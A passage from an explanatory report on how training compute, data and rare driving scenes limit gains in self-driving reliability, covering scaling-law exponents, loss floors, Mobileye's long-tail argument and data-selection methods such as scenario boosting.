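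| Huang and colleagues | 2.2 to 120 million segments | 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Prediction loss, with example drives in real traffic | Exponent of about 0.10 for data; little benefit from models above about 94 million parameters |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Two sizes of image network | Path error, and distance between failures in simulation | With plenty of data, the larger network improved faster |
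| Yao and colleagues | Undisclosed | Below 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Open-loop scores for prediction and perception | Scores improved, but the largest models overfitted |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Varied the amount of data | Open-loop and closed-loop scores | Power law in data; extra gains from unusual situations |
| Hu and colleagues | 4,700 hours | Four orders of magnitude of compute | Quality of generated video | Improved with compute |
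| Harmel and colleagues | 600 to 6,000 hours | 0.75 to 25 million parameters; about 55-fold in GPU hours | Collisions and route departures in simulation | Failures fell from 3.12% to 0.88% of segments as model and data grew together |

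## Converting added compute into nines

Scaling experiments report progress as an exponent, but a forecast of road safety needs a price: how much more compute a developer has to use to gain one nine. Without a floor, the conversion takes a few lines. Start from

failure rate = *a* × compute^(−*b*)

If the developer multiplies compute by *m*, the failure rate changes by a factor of *m*^(−*b*). Gaining a nine means cutting the failure rate to a tenth, so *m*^(−*b*) has to equal 1/10. Solving for *m* gives

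compute multiple per nine = 10^(1/*b*)

Each additional nine requires 100 times the compute if the exponent *b* is 0.5, and 10,000 times if it is 0.25. Because halving *b* squares this multiplier, a small error in *b* can make a forecast badly wrong.

Turning these multiples into years requires a growth rate. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

years per nine = 1 / (*b* × log₁₀ *g*)

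Growth in training compute is best documented for language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. The table uses both rates and includes the compute needed to gain 2.5 nines, the gap between the average US driver and Mobileye's target.

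| Exponent | Compute for one nine | Compute for 2.5 nines | Years per nine at 5× a year | Years per nine at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10²⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 29 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ | 14 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100,000 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The simulated failures in Zoox's experiments imply an exponent of about 0.11 when only the model grew and about 0.32 when the set of recordings grew too. Adding a nine would take about a billion times the compute in the first case and about 1,300 times in the second.

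No one could afford to keep scaling up training for the longer periods in the table. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, because chips get cheaper more slowly than training runs grow. If a developer's training run costs $1 million today, adding a nine would take a run costing about $36 million at an exponent of 0.5, $1.3 billion at 0.25, and about $60 trillion at 0.1.

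### Whether driving compute grows as fast

The fivefold figure is for language models, and a comparable one for driving models is hard to find. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company more than doubled its training compute in Texas, measured in megawatts, in the first half of 2026. If Tesla kept up that pace, its capacity would grow at least fourfold a year, and adding a nine at an exponent of 0.25 would take at most 6.6 years. But megawatts measure electric power rather than computation, and Tesla also uses these computers to develop humanoid robots.

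Three months earlier, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) had listed capacity equal to more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one cluster, Cortex 1, and more than 130,000 in a second, Cortex 2. The Cortex 2 figure included capacity that Tesla still expected to install. *Tesla FSD Cortex AI supercluster is running at full capacity* (2025), from the fan site Tesla Oracle, reported that Tesla had credited Cortex in its release notes with a fivefold increase in training compute. This was a single increase over an unstated period, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

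A company's total capacity also exceeds the compute used to train any one model, since engineers use the same machines for simulations, experiments and failed runs. The fivefold annual growth rate is therefore an assumption borrowed from another field, and it may not last even there. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If they didn't make up the difference with more chips, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and gaining a nine at an exponent of 0.25 would take 7.2 years instead of 5.7.

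### What a floor does to the price

The formula so far lets the failure rate fall for ever. With a floor, extra compute reduces only the failures above it:

new failure rate = floor + (today's rate − floor) × *m*^(−*b*)

Suppose a fleet has 100 failures over some distance, and the exponent is 0.25. The number of failures either has no floor or has a floor of ten, meaning that more compute can't prevent ten of the 100 failures.

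| Compute | Failures, no floor | Nines gained | Failures, floor of 10 | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 times | 32 | 0.5 | 38 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 times | 10 | 1.0 | 19 | 0.7 |
| 10⁸ times | 1 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| 10¹² times | 0.1 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 0.996 |

If a tenth of today's failures are ones that more compute cannot prevent, no amount of compute will add a full nine. If the share is smaller, adding a nine is possible but requires more compute than if every failure were preventable. With a share of 1%, it takes about 15,000 times today's compute instead of 10,000. With 5% it takes 130,000 times, and with 9% it takes 69 million times.

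Waymo's record suggests a floor of a tenth is plausible for injury crashes, since other drivers cause many of them. If better driving couldn't have prevented a quarter of the 88 front-to-rear crashes, the floor would be 22 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, or 12%. In that case, more compute alone could not gain Waymo another full nine on injury crashes, although it might on the crashes its own cars cause.

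Researchers who leave the floor out of their formula will also measure too low an exponent. The exponent they measure is roughly *b* times the share of the error above the floor. In the example, that share is 90% at first, so an exponent of 0.25 looks like 0.225. With 10,000 times the compute, nine of the 19 remaining failures are above the floor, so the same exponent looks like 0.12.

### Mobileye's 10⁴⁰

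In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used a calculation of this kind to argue that scale alone is too slow a route to safe driving. They assumed that loss falls with the number of parameters and the amount of data, each with an exponent of 0.1. They then calculated how much of both it would take to cut loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, the kind of leap they said safety-critical driving needs. Each of the four added nines takes 10¹⁰ times more parameters and data, so all four take roughly 10⁴⁰ times more, which they called "a wall".

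The arithmetic is right, but the compute required would be even greater than the headline number. The model and the dataset would each have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, so it would have to grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰.

The exponent is more doubtful. In a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute an exponent below 0.1 to "the Chinchilla law", named after a Google DeepMind language model. The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and data. Their exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, both measured above a loss floor of 1.69.

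Even those values were somewhat off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart, fitted the same formula again, and obtained values of 0.348 and 0.366, with a floor of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values.

In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, using formulas with no floor. Mobileye's 0.1 is close to these values and to the data exponent that Huang and colleagues measured on human driving.

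The table repeats Mobileye's calculation with each set of exponents. For the two versions of the Chinchilla law, the calculation applies the target reduction only to the part of the loss above the floor.

| Exponents | More parameters, four nines | More data, four nines | More compute, four nines | More compute, one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, no floor | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10²⁰ |
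| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 10⁵³ | 10⁴² | 10⁸⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, above a floor | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁶ | 3 million |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, above a floor | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 400,000 |

In Kaplan and colleagues' row, the parameter multiple times the data multiple doesn't equal the compute multiple, because each of their laws applies when the other resources are plentiful.

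Much of the gap between 10⁸⁰ and 10²² comes from the floor rather than from a dispute about facts. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97, of which 1.82 was floor, so unlimited compute could have removed only another 8%. When a third of the loss lies above the floor, a pure power-law fit gives an exponent of 0.05 even though the true exponent is 0.15. Later work gives similarly low values. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and includes two sets of language-model results in which loss fell with compute at an exponent of about 0.048.

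Kaplan and colleagues warned that their curve "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature, and found that projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. Mobileye extends a pure power law to a loss 10,000 times lower. If driving data has a loss floor similar to that of language, total loss will never reach 10⁻², let alone 10⁻⁶.

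Mobileye's practical conclusion is better supported than its number. Even with the corrected Chinchilla exponents, adding four nines would take 32 years of compute growing fivefold a year, and data would run short much sooner. Waymo's largest published training set held about 500,000 hours, while all the vehicles in the United States drive about 111 billion hours a year, or 220,000 times as much. Recording all of those hours would add about half a nine at a data exponent of 0.1, 1.5 nines at 0.28 and two nines at 0.366.

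But a developer may not need four nines. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't say whether their 10⁻² is per mile, per hour or per decision, and a fleet that already matches human drivers may need only one or two more nines. At the corrected exponents, one more nine would take about eight years of fivefold annual growth in compute.

### Why loss is not a failure rate

All these calculations treat loss as if it were the probability of a failure. If the car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right, even a perfect model has some loss, but a self-driving car that keeps its distance is safe either way. Much of this irreducible loss may therefore be harmless, and it is reasonable to exclude it, as the Chinchilla rows do, but the remaining loss still isn't a failure rate.

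The loss itself is fairly predictable. Before OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4, it fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code. A driving company could probably do the same. It would still need to know how failures change when the loss above the floor changes. A simple assumption is

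failure rate ∝ (loss above the floor)^*k*

The exponent for failures is then *k* × *b*. If *k* is 1, failures fall in proportion to loss, and at *b* = 0.15 each additional nine requires about 5 million times as much compute.

Failures can fall faster than loss when each failure requires several errors. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the network misses her in three separate checks, and the misses are independent. Halving the chance of each miss then cuts the chance of hitting her to an eighth. Here *k* is 3, the exponent for failures is 0.45, and each added nine takes only about 170 times as much compute. In practice the misses won't be fully independent, so *k* would be lower.

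Failures can also fall more slowly than loss. Suppose ordinary driving accounts for 99.9% of the loss above the floor, while rare situations account for the other 0.1% and all of the crashes. If added compute halves the loss on ordinary driving but doesn't change the loss on rare situations, total loss falls by almost half and the number of crashes stays the same. If *k* were 0.5, adding a nine at *b* = 0.15 would require about 2 × 10¹³ times the compute.

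Hoffmann and colleagues' results show both patterns in language models. They compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model trained with the same compute but with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla's loss was lower on all 19 collections of text in one test, typically by about 4%. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla got 32.5% wrong and Gopher about 40%. That is a reduction of nearly a fifth, several times the proportional reduction in loss.

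The gain was uneven, however. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics, its accuracy was 32%, compared with Gopher's 37%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. For a self-driving car, a similar result would mean a better average score but more failures in some situations, such as unprotected left turns.

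Changing what the model learns from can also lower the failure rate without a larger model. Reinforcement learning, for example, added nearly 1.4 nines to the reliability of Zoox's largest model in simulation. That training also used compute, but for a different objective, so the scaling law for imitation loss couldn't have predicted the gain. A forecaster who has only a loss curve has to guess *k*, and guessing 0.5 instead of 3 changes the compute needed to add a nine by a factor of about 10¹¹.

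### What the march of nines implies

Karpathy's "march of nines" is a rule that relates work directly to reliability, without using a loss curve. In the interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* in October 2025, Karpathy said, "Every single nine is a constant amount of work." The implication for compute depends on how one interprets "work."

Suppose it means a fixed quantity of added compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOPs for each nine. The failure rate would then fall exponentially as compute grew:

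failure rate = starting rate × 10^(−added compute / 10²⁴)

No published scaling experiment on driving shows nines of reliability increasing even roughly in proportion to compute. If they did, ten nines would cost ten times as much as one. With spending on compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that could afford one nine this year could then afford five next year and 25 the year after.

The other reading is that each nine takes the same *multiple* of compute, which is a power law. At an exponent of 0.5, a developer that reached one level of reliability with 10²⁴ FLOPs would need 10²⁶ for the next nine and 10²⁸ for the one after. But if compute also grows by a constant factor each year, each nine takes the same amount of time.

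This second reading fits the scaling experiments and Karpathy's recollection that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. His recollection can't supply the exponent, because nobody has published Tesla's compute growth or failure counts for that period. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased 3,125-fold over five years, and two or three nines would imply an exponent between 0.57 and 0.86, far above what the driving experiments found. The calculation also attributes all of Tesla's improvement to compute, whereas Karpathy spoke of "pockets of behavior that need patching", which is largely engineers' work. His account of the march of nines is still a useful warning against expecting the last nine to come easily.

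### What the car can run

A developer can train as large a model as it can afford, but the car has to run the result. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a transformer does about two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of input, that it processes. Assume that a driving model processes 10,000 tokens for each decision, that the car's computer can do 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that it does 10¹² operations for each joule of energy. These round numbers are only illustrative:

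| Parameters | Time per decision | Distance covered at 30 mph | Power for ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.02 seconds | 0.3 metres | 20 watts |
| 1 billion | 0.2 seconds | 2.7 metres | 200 watts |
| 10 billion | 2 seconds | 27 metres | 2,000 watts |

The two larger models couldn't make ten decisions a second on this computer. A computer fast enough to run them at that rate would need the power listed in the last column. An electric car that uses 250 watt-hours a mile draws 5,000 watts at 20 miles an hour, so a 2,000-watt computer would cut its range in city traffic by more than a quarter.

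Cost is a third limit. A developer pays for a training run once but has to buy an onboard computer for every car. Tesla had 1.48 million active subscriptions to its supervised system in mid-2026, and adding $1,000 of computing hardware to that many cars would cost about $1.5 billion.

Patel guessed in the interview that the models in self-driving cars have tens of millions of parameters, and Karpathy thought he was "roughly right". Neither cited a current system. If they are right, onboard models are about as large as those in Waymo's scaling study, where the best model size grew as compute^0.63. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in compute, enough to add one nine at an exponent of 0.25, would require a model about 330 times larger. A model with 100 million parameters would grow to 33 billion and take more than six seconds per decision on the computer in the example.

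If the developer keeps the model small instead, more data can't remove the error caused by its limited size. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, this error makes up about half of the loss above the irreducible minimum when model size and data are balanced, so more data can remove only the other half. If driving followed the same formula and failures fell in proportion to the loss above that minimum, a car with a fixed model size could gain at most 0.3 of a nine from extra data.

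Some of this is avoidable, because developers needn't use the balance of model size and data that is best for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small language models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends so that the models need less compute to run. Under the corrected formula, a model half the best size needs about 26% more training compute to reach the same loss. A model a quarter of the best size needs about 4.5 times as much, and a model smaller than about a seventh of the best size can't reach that loss with any amount of data.

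Better software and chips also raise the limit. Tesla says it cut its onboard network's response time by up to 20% in April 2026, which would leave room for a model up to 25% larger. It finished designing its next onboard chip, AI5, the same month. Cars already on the road keep their old computers, though, so Tesla also has to make models that run on those. For FSD v14 lite, a version of its supervised system, it distils the driving behaviour of the model for its AI4 computer into a model for the older AI3 computer and cameras.

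Distillation works partly because a large teacher model's outputs give the student model more information than recorded driving does. A recording of a junction shows only the path the driver took, while the teacher can assign a 60% probability to going left and 40% to going right. The teacher can also label as many new or simulated scenes as the developer wants, so the student has less trouble with noisy or scarce data. The student's size still limits how much it can learn.

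A student that makes mistakes of its own therefore sets another lower limit on the car's failure rate. Suppose it repeats all the teacher's failures and adds ten over the same distance. If more training compute cuts the teacher's failures from 100 to ten, the student's fall from 110 to 20, a gain of 0.74 of a nine. If the developer then improves the teacher by another full nine, the student's failures fall only from 20 to 11, a gain of 0.26. After that, a better onboard computer would reduce the car's failures more than a larger training run would.

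## Why rare situations slow the gains

Even if a car could run a model of any size, more training on ordinary driving might do little to improve how it handles the scenes that matter most for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Such scenes belong to the *long tail* of driving, the many situations that are each rare but together account for much of the risk.

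If we assume, for illustration, that one in every 100 million 10-second clips of driving shows a fallen rider, there would be one such clip every 280,000 hours, or every 5.6 million miles at 20 miles an hour. Waymo's largest published training set, about 500,000 hours, would contain about two such clips.

Training lowers the average loss over all clips. Suppose one clip in 100 million shows a fallen rider, and the model has a loss of 5 on those clips and 0.5 on ordinary ones. The fallen-rider clips then add 0.00000005 to the average. Improving ordinary predictions by a tenth of one percent would lower the average by 0.0005, which is 10,000 times as much as eliminating the loss on fallen riders. Training on the average therefore does very little to correct this failure.

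The failure recurs whenever the scene does, so a fleet driving 208 million miles a year would meet about 37 fallen riders and hit all of them. If Waymo's cars had this fault in addition to their present crashes, they would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. But if one rider in ten died, the fault would cause 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human driving causes in total over the same distance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that a long mean time between failures is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can achieve it and still have a failure that engineers could reproduce at will.

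Solving the fallen-rider case would still leave the other rare scenes unsolved. A million different scenes, each as rare as this one, would together make up 1% of all clips. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare searching for them to looking for hay in a haystack.

### Signal and noise for one rare scene

In their companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the stronger claim that ordinary driving also interferes with learning from rare scenes. Their argument starts from *stochastic gradient descent*, the basic method for training networks. After each example or small batch, this method adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that example or batch.

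Every clip of a fallen rider shifts the relevant parameters the same way, towards stopping or steering around the rider. If *p* is the share of clips that show a fallen rider, these shifts add up over *T* clips to a signal of about *p* × *T*.

Ordinary clips often have more than one right answer. At a fork where half of all drivers go left, a perfect model gives each direction a probability of 50%. But each recording shows only one choice, so one clip pushes the model towards the left and the next towards the right. The pushes cancel on average but not exactly, and as with coin tosses, what remains after *T* of them grows as √*T*. Only a small part of each push affects what the model does about the rider. If the input has *d* dimensions, a random push has a component of about 1/√*d* in any one direction. The noise is therefore about √(*T*/*d*), and

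signal ÷ noise = *p* × *T* ÷ √(*T*/*d*) = *p* × √(*T* × *d*)

The model can learn the scene reliably once this ratio reaches about one, which takes

*T* ≈ 1 / (*d* × *p*²)

For the fallen rider, *p* is 10⁻⁸. If *d* is 10,000, the model needs 10¹² clips, or 2.8 billion hours of driving, which is about 5,600 times Waymo's published training set. Those clips would contain 10,000 fallen riders, equal to the noise of √(10¹²/10⁴) = 10,000.

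Learning a scene ten times rarer would take 100 times as many clips, which would contain 100,000 examples of it. So a developer has to find more examples of a rarer scene and search longer for each one.

### From one scene to the whole tail

To get from one scene to a scaling law, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank scenes from the most common to the rarest. They assume that each scene's frequency is proportional to rank^(−*β*), a Zipf distribution. The closer *β* is to 1, the heavier the tail, meaning that rare scenes make up more of the total.

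The model learns common scenes first. Its remaining error is the combined frequency of all the scenes it hasn't reached, which is proportional to rank^(1−*β*). Combining this with the number of examples each scene needs gives

error ∝ *T*^(−(*β*−1)/(2*β*))

At *β* = 1.25, the error falls as rank^(−0.25), so cutting it to a tenth means learning 10,000 times as many scenes. The rarest of them appears 10^(4 × 1.25) = 100,000 times less often than the rarest scene the model had learned before. Because the data needed grows with the square of rarity, the model needs 10¹⁰ times as much. The error therefore falls as data^(−0.1), and this exponent of 0.1 is the value behind Mobileye's 10⁴⁰. At *β* = 2 the exponent is 0.25, so the same cut in error takes 10,000 times as much data. As *β* approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero.

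### How far the argument reaches

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained by plain gradient descent on data they constructed. 90% of the examples are of one common kind, whose correct label is set by a coin toss. The other 10% are spread over many rare examples, each with a fixed label. They call the result a rigorous proof, but in their appendix they estimate the typical sizes of the signal and the noise rather than following the whole network through training. They conjecture that deep networks do even worse.

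The construction leaves out two features of real driving, one that makes rare situations easier to learn and one that makes them harder. First, the construction gives its rare examples arbitrary labels, so learning one doesn't help with the next. In real driving, a model that has learned to avoid a fallen cyclist has probably learned something about fallen motorcyclists. Second, each rare example in the construction always looks the same. Real fallen riders may be wearing dark clothes at night or be half hidden behind a motorcycle, so a model that recognises one may miss another.

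Most large networks are also trained with methods other than plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular one, rescales the steps so that parameters that rarely get large gradients still change. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that, in a simplified problem, gradient descent learns common categories faster than rare ones, while a simple stand-in for Adam learns all categories equally fast. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon, a newer method, learns rare categories better than Adam does.

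These results don't refute Mobileye's argument. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) found that the stand-in for Adam scales much better than gradient descent when word frequencies follow 1/rank, as they do in ordinary text. But it scales worse than gradient descent when the tail is lighter, and Mobileye's formula applies only to those lighter tails, where *β* is above 1. Kunstner and Bach studied training without random noise, so they didn't test the part of Mobileye's argument that depends on noise.

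The biggest gap is that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't measure *β* for driving. They use 1.25 because it produces an exponent of 0.1. Chinchilla's data exponents, 0.28 and the corrected 0.37, would imply a *β* of 2.3 to 3.7. Huang and colleagues did measure an exponent of 0.10 for driving, which implies a *β* of 1.25. But *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an exponent of 0.188 for path error, which implies 1.6. At that exponent, adding a nine of reliability takes about 200,000 times as much data, instead of ten billion times.

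Inferring *β* from an exponent assumes that the theory is right. An independent estimate would require counting how often each kind of scene occurs. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses this kind of frequency ranking to decide which scenes in its dataset count as long-tail. But that tail includes all night driving, which is millions of times more common than the fallen rider, and one value of *β* may not hold over such a range. The estimate also depends on whether a fallen rider in the rain counts as a separate scene.

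Mobileye has a commercial interest in this pessimistic conclusion, but two academic researchers had already reached a similar one. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the difficulty comes from the rarity of dangerous situations combined with the vast number of variables in a driving scene, and that the shape of the tail isn't essential. In their analysis, if one clip in a million is safety-critical and the rest contribute nothing on average, estimating the direction of each training step from all the data gives at least a million times the variance of estimating it from the safety-critical clips alone. They also say that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000, while the ratios in driving often exceed a million.

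### Other theories of small exponents

A theory published three months before Mobileye's reaches the same exponent by another route. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, also assume that a model learns patterns in order of frequency and that its remaining error is the combined frequency of those it hasn't learned. In their account of data, though, a model needs to see each pattern only a fixed number of times, however rare it is. The number of examples then grows as 1/*p* instead of 1/*p*², which doubles the exponent:

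| *β* | Exponent if examples grow as 1/*p*² | Data for one nine | Exponent if examples grow as 1/*p* | Data for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.045 | 10²² times | 0.09 | 10¹¹ times |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10¹⁰ times | 0.20 | 100,000 times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 1 million times | 0.33 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10,000 times | 0.50 | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 0.67 | 32 times |

In Zou and colleagues' analysis of compute, the number of training steps needed to learn a pattern again grows roughly as 1/*p*², because gradient descent learns frequent patterns faster than their frequency alone would suggest. At *β* = 1.25, this gives an exponent of 0.1 for compute, the same as Mobileye's, and it does not depend on ambiguous labels. Zou and colleagues' experiments confirmed the formulas, but on synthetic data built to follow the assumed distribution. The agreement with Mobileye shows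 that a heavy tail can slow learning in more than one way, but not that driving has such a tail.

Ambiguity alone doesn't slow learning in this way. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which some examples have far noisier labels than others. If the average noise is finite, the error still falls in proportion to 1/*N* once the number of examples, *N*, is well above the number of parameters, so each extra nine of reliability takes ten times the data. Levi's hard examples are hard because their labels are noisy, not because they are rare, and all the examples share the same features. The slow learning in Mobileye's model therefore depends on each rare scene containing something that can't be learned from other scenes.

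*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues instead that the exponents of language models are fixed at about 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute, regardless of the tail. It attributes the slow fall in loss to the mathematical function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On this theory, the frequencies in the data affect the height of the loss curve but not its steepness. Cutting the loss above its floor tenfold would then take 1,000 times the data or a million times the compute, whatever *β* is. Liu and Gore's formulas fit several families of language models, but they acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification.

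Other work also weakens the case for a link between tails in the data and scaling exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) says the origin of the exponents is still in dispute.

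This dispute matters less than it might seem for the fallen rider, because all of these theories of exponents concern average loss. A driving model could improve along Liu and Gore's faster curve for years while the car it controls still hit every fallen rider.

### What scale might do for rare scenes

People who favour scale can reply that a driving model needn't learn everything from driving. A model trained on a large share of the internet's images and video has already processed many examples of people lying down, from many angles, so it needs driving data only to learn to stop for a person in the road.

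Such transfer increases *p* in Mobileye's formula. Suppose people lying or crouching in the road for any reason appear in one clip in a million, 100 times as often as fallen riders. If the model treats them all as one kind of scene, it needs one ten-thousandth as many clips, or about 280,000 hours, which is less than Waymo's published training set contains.

Waymo says that a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini gives its driving software "hints" in situations far outside the software's training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. Waymo gives no figure for how often the hints are right. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* states another problem in its title. A model might describe a fallen rider correctly and still plan a path through him.

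Zheng and colleagues provide some direct evidence that skills transfer to new scenes. They left two kinds of scene out of training, including steering round an obstacle at highway speed. A model trained on 50,000 examples of other driving predicted paths much worse in these scenes than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million examples, most of the gap closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some familiar scenes. The researchers think it combined two skills it had seen separately, driving at high speed and steering round obstacles at low speed. But a fallen rider may not resemble anything in the driving data, in which case the model may lack the skills it would need to combine.

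Reinforcement learning offers another way around the shortage, because a simulator can place a fallen rider on every bend. A reward can also score two safe choices equally, which avoids some of the noise from copying a single driver's choice. But if the simulator generates scenes only as often as they occur on real roads, Liu and Feng's argument applies to reinforcement learning too, so developers have to deliberately make rare scenes more frequent.

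It's less clear that larger models need fewer examples of each rare scene. Naumann and colleagues found that a larger network improved faster when data was plentiful, but Huang and colleagues found little benefit above about 94 million parameters. Mobileye's formula doesn't settle this, because *d* describes the input, not the size of the network. Even if a larger model increased *d* tenfold, it would need a tenth as many clips in total to learn a given scene, while a scene ten times rarer would need 100 times as many.

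### Changing what the model trains on

All these replies change the effective frequency of the rare scene. Developers can also change it directly by choosing what goes into the training set. By Mobileye's formula, showing the model fallen riders 100 times as often cuts the number of clips it needs from 10¹² to 10⁸, and the number of fallen riders in those clips from 10,000 to 100.

The developer needs new examples because repeating the same clips isn't enough. If a 500,000-hour dataset contained two fallen riders, the developer would have to repeat each clip about 90 times to reach that frequency, and the network might just memorise two jackets and two stretches of road. Developers usually find new examples by *mining*, which means searching a fleet's recordings for unusual scenes.

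For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of rare driving situations, Waymo researchers ran an automated search that kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the recordings. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of the results, leaving 0.03% of the recordings. A fleet the size of Waymo's would pass about 100 fallen riders in under three years, but a search can save only the ones it detects. If the software misclassifies the rider as a bin bag, the search may miss the clip because it looks like ordinary driving.

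The choice of clips also matters. In an earlier version of their argument, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that crashes alone make a poor training set. The model also needs near misses, because it learns by comparing what worked with what didn't. Long stretches of a crash recording may also be uninformative if nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

Zheng and colleagues measured what *oversampling*, or raising the share of chosen scenes, can do. They picked two of their 23 kinds of scene in which their model did badly, both of which involved moving between a main road and a side road. They then added examples of these while keeping the whole training set the same size:

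| Scene | Examples in training | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the first kind of scene, about 17,000 extra examples cut the error by a third. If the error there followed the overall exponent of 0.188, the same cut would have required a training set eight times larger, with nearly 15 million more examples of general driving. This rough comparison suggests that choosing data well can help far more than adding general driving data.

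The result is a limited guide to safety because it concerns path error in an open-loop test, not crashes. The rarer of the two scenes made up about one example in 3,100, so it was over 30,000 times as common as the fallen rider. The table also doesn't show whether the model got worse at the scenes that lost examples. But Zheng and colleagues' closed-loop tests are consistent with the result. The power law held only for path error, and when the model drove in simulation, its safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly as the training set grew from 200,000 to 700,000 examples. They suggest that further gains in safety may depend more on which scenes the data contains than on how many.

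When developers have too few recordings of a rare situation, they can generate more scenes. Mobileye shows artificial videos of debris on the road and can reproduce the same scene at night, in rain or in snow. A *world model*, a network trained to predict how a scene develops, can also show what happens if the car brakes or swerves. These tools can turn two examples of a fallen rider into thousands. But if the generator was trained on few examples of fallen riders, the ones it produces may all look alike, and the driving model may learn to recognise quirks in the generated images instead of people.

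### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's method, *scenario boosting*, changes the goal of training as well as the data. It adapts *boosting*, a technique by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire that repeatedly finds the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. Classical boosting works badly for driving because a single mislabelled clip can keep gaining weight, and because it can only reweight scenes already in the training set.

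Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore apply the weight to whole kinds of scene. Written out, the goal is to choose the network's parameters so as to minimise

the largest, over all scenarios, of (the average loss over many variations of that scenario)

One strange clip of a fallen rider has little effect on this average because it is only one of the scenario's variations. But if the model fails on most of them, the scenario becomes the one it handles worst, and training concentrates on it until the model does worse on another.

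An AI agent called Meteor looks for these scenarios in a database of millions of hours of driving, where a vision-language model has described and scored every clip. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that the driving model recognized a person only when the head, torso and legs were visible together. It then searched for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" to find similar scenes. If the driving model does significantly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips for training, adding generated clips if there are too few real ones. This might teach the driving model to handle the fallen rider even if no one at Mobileye had thought of that case.

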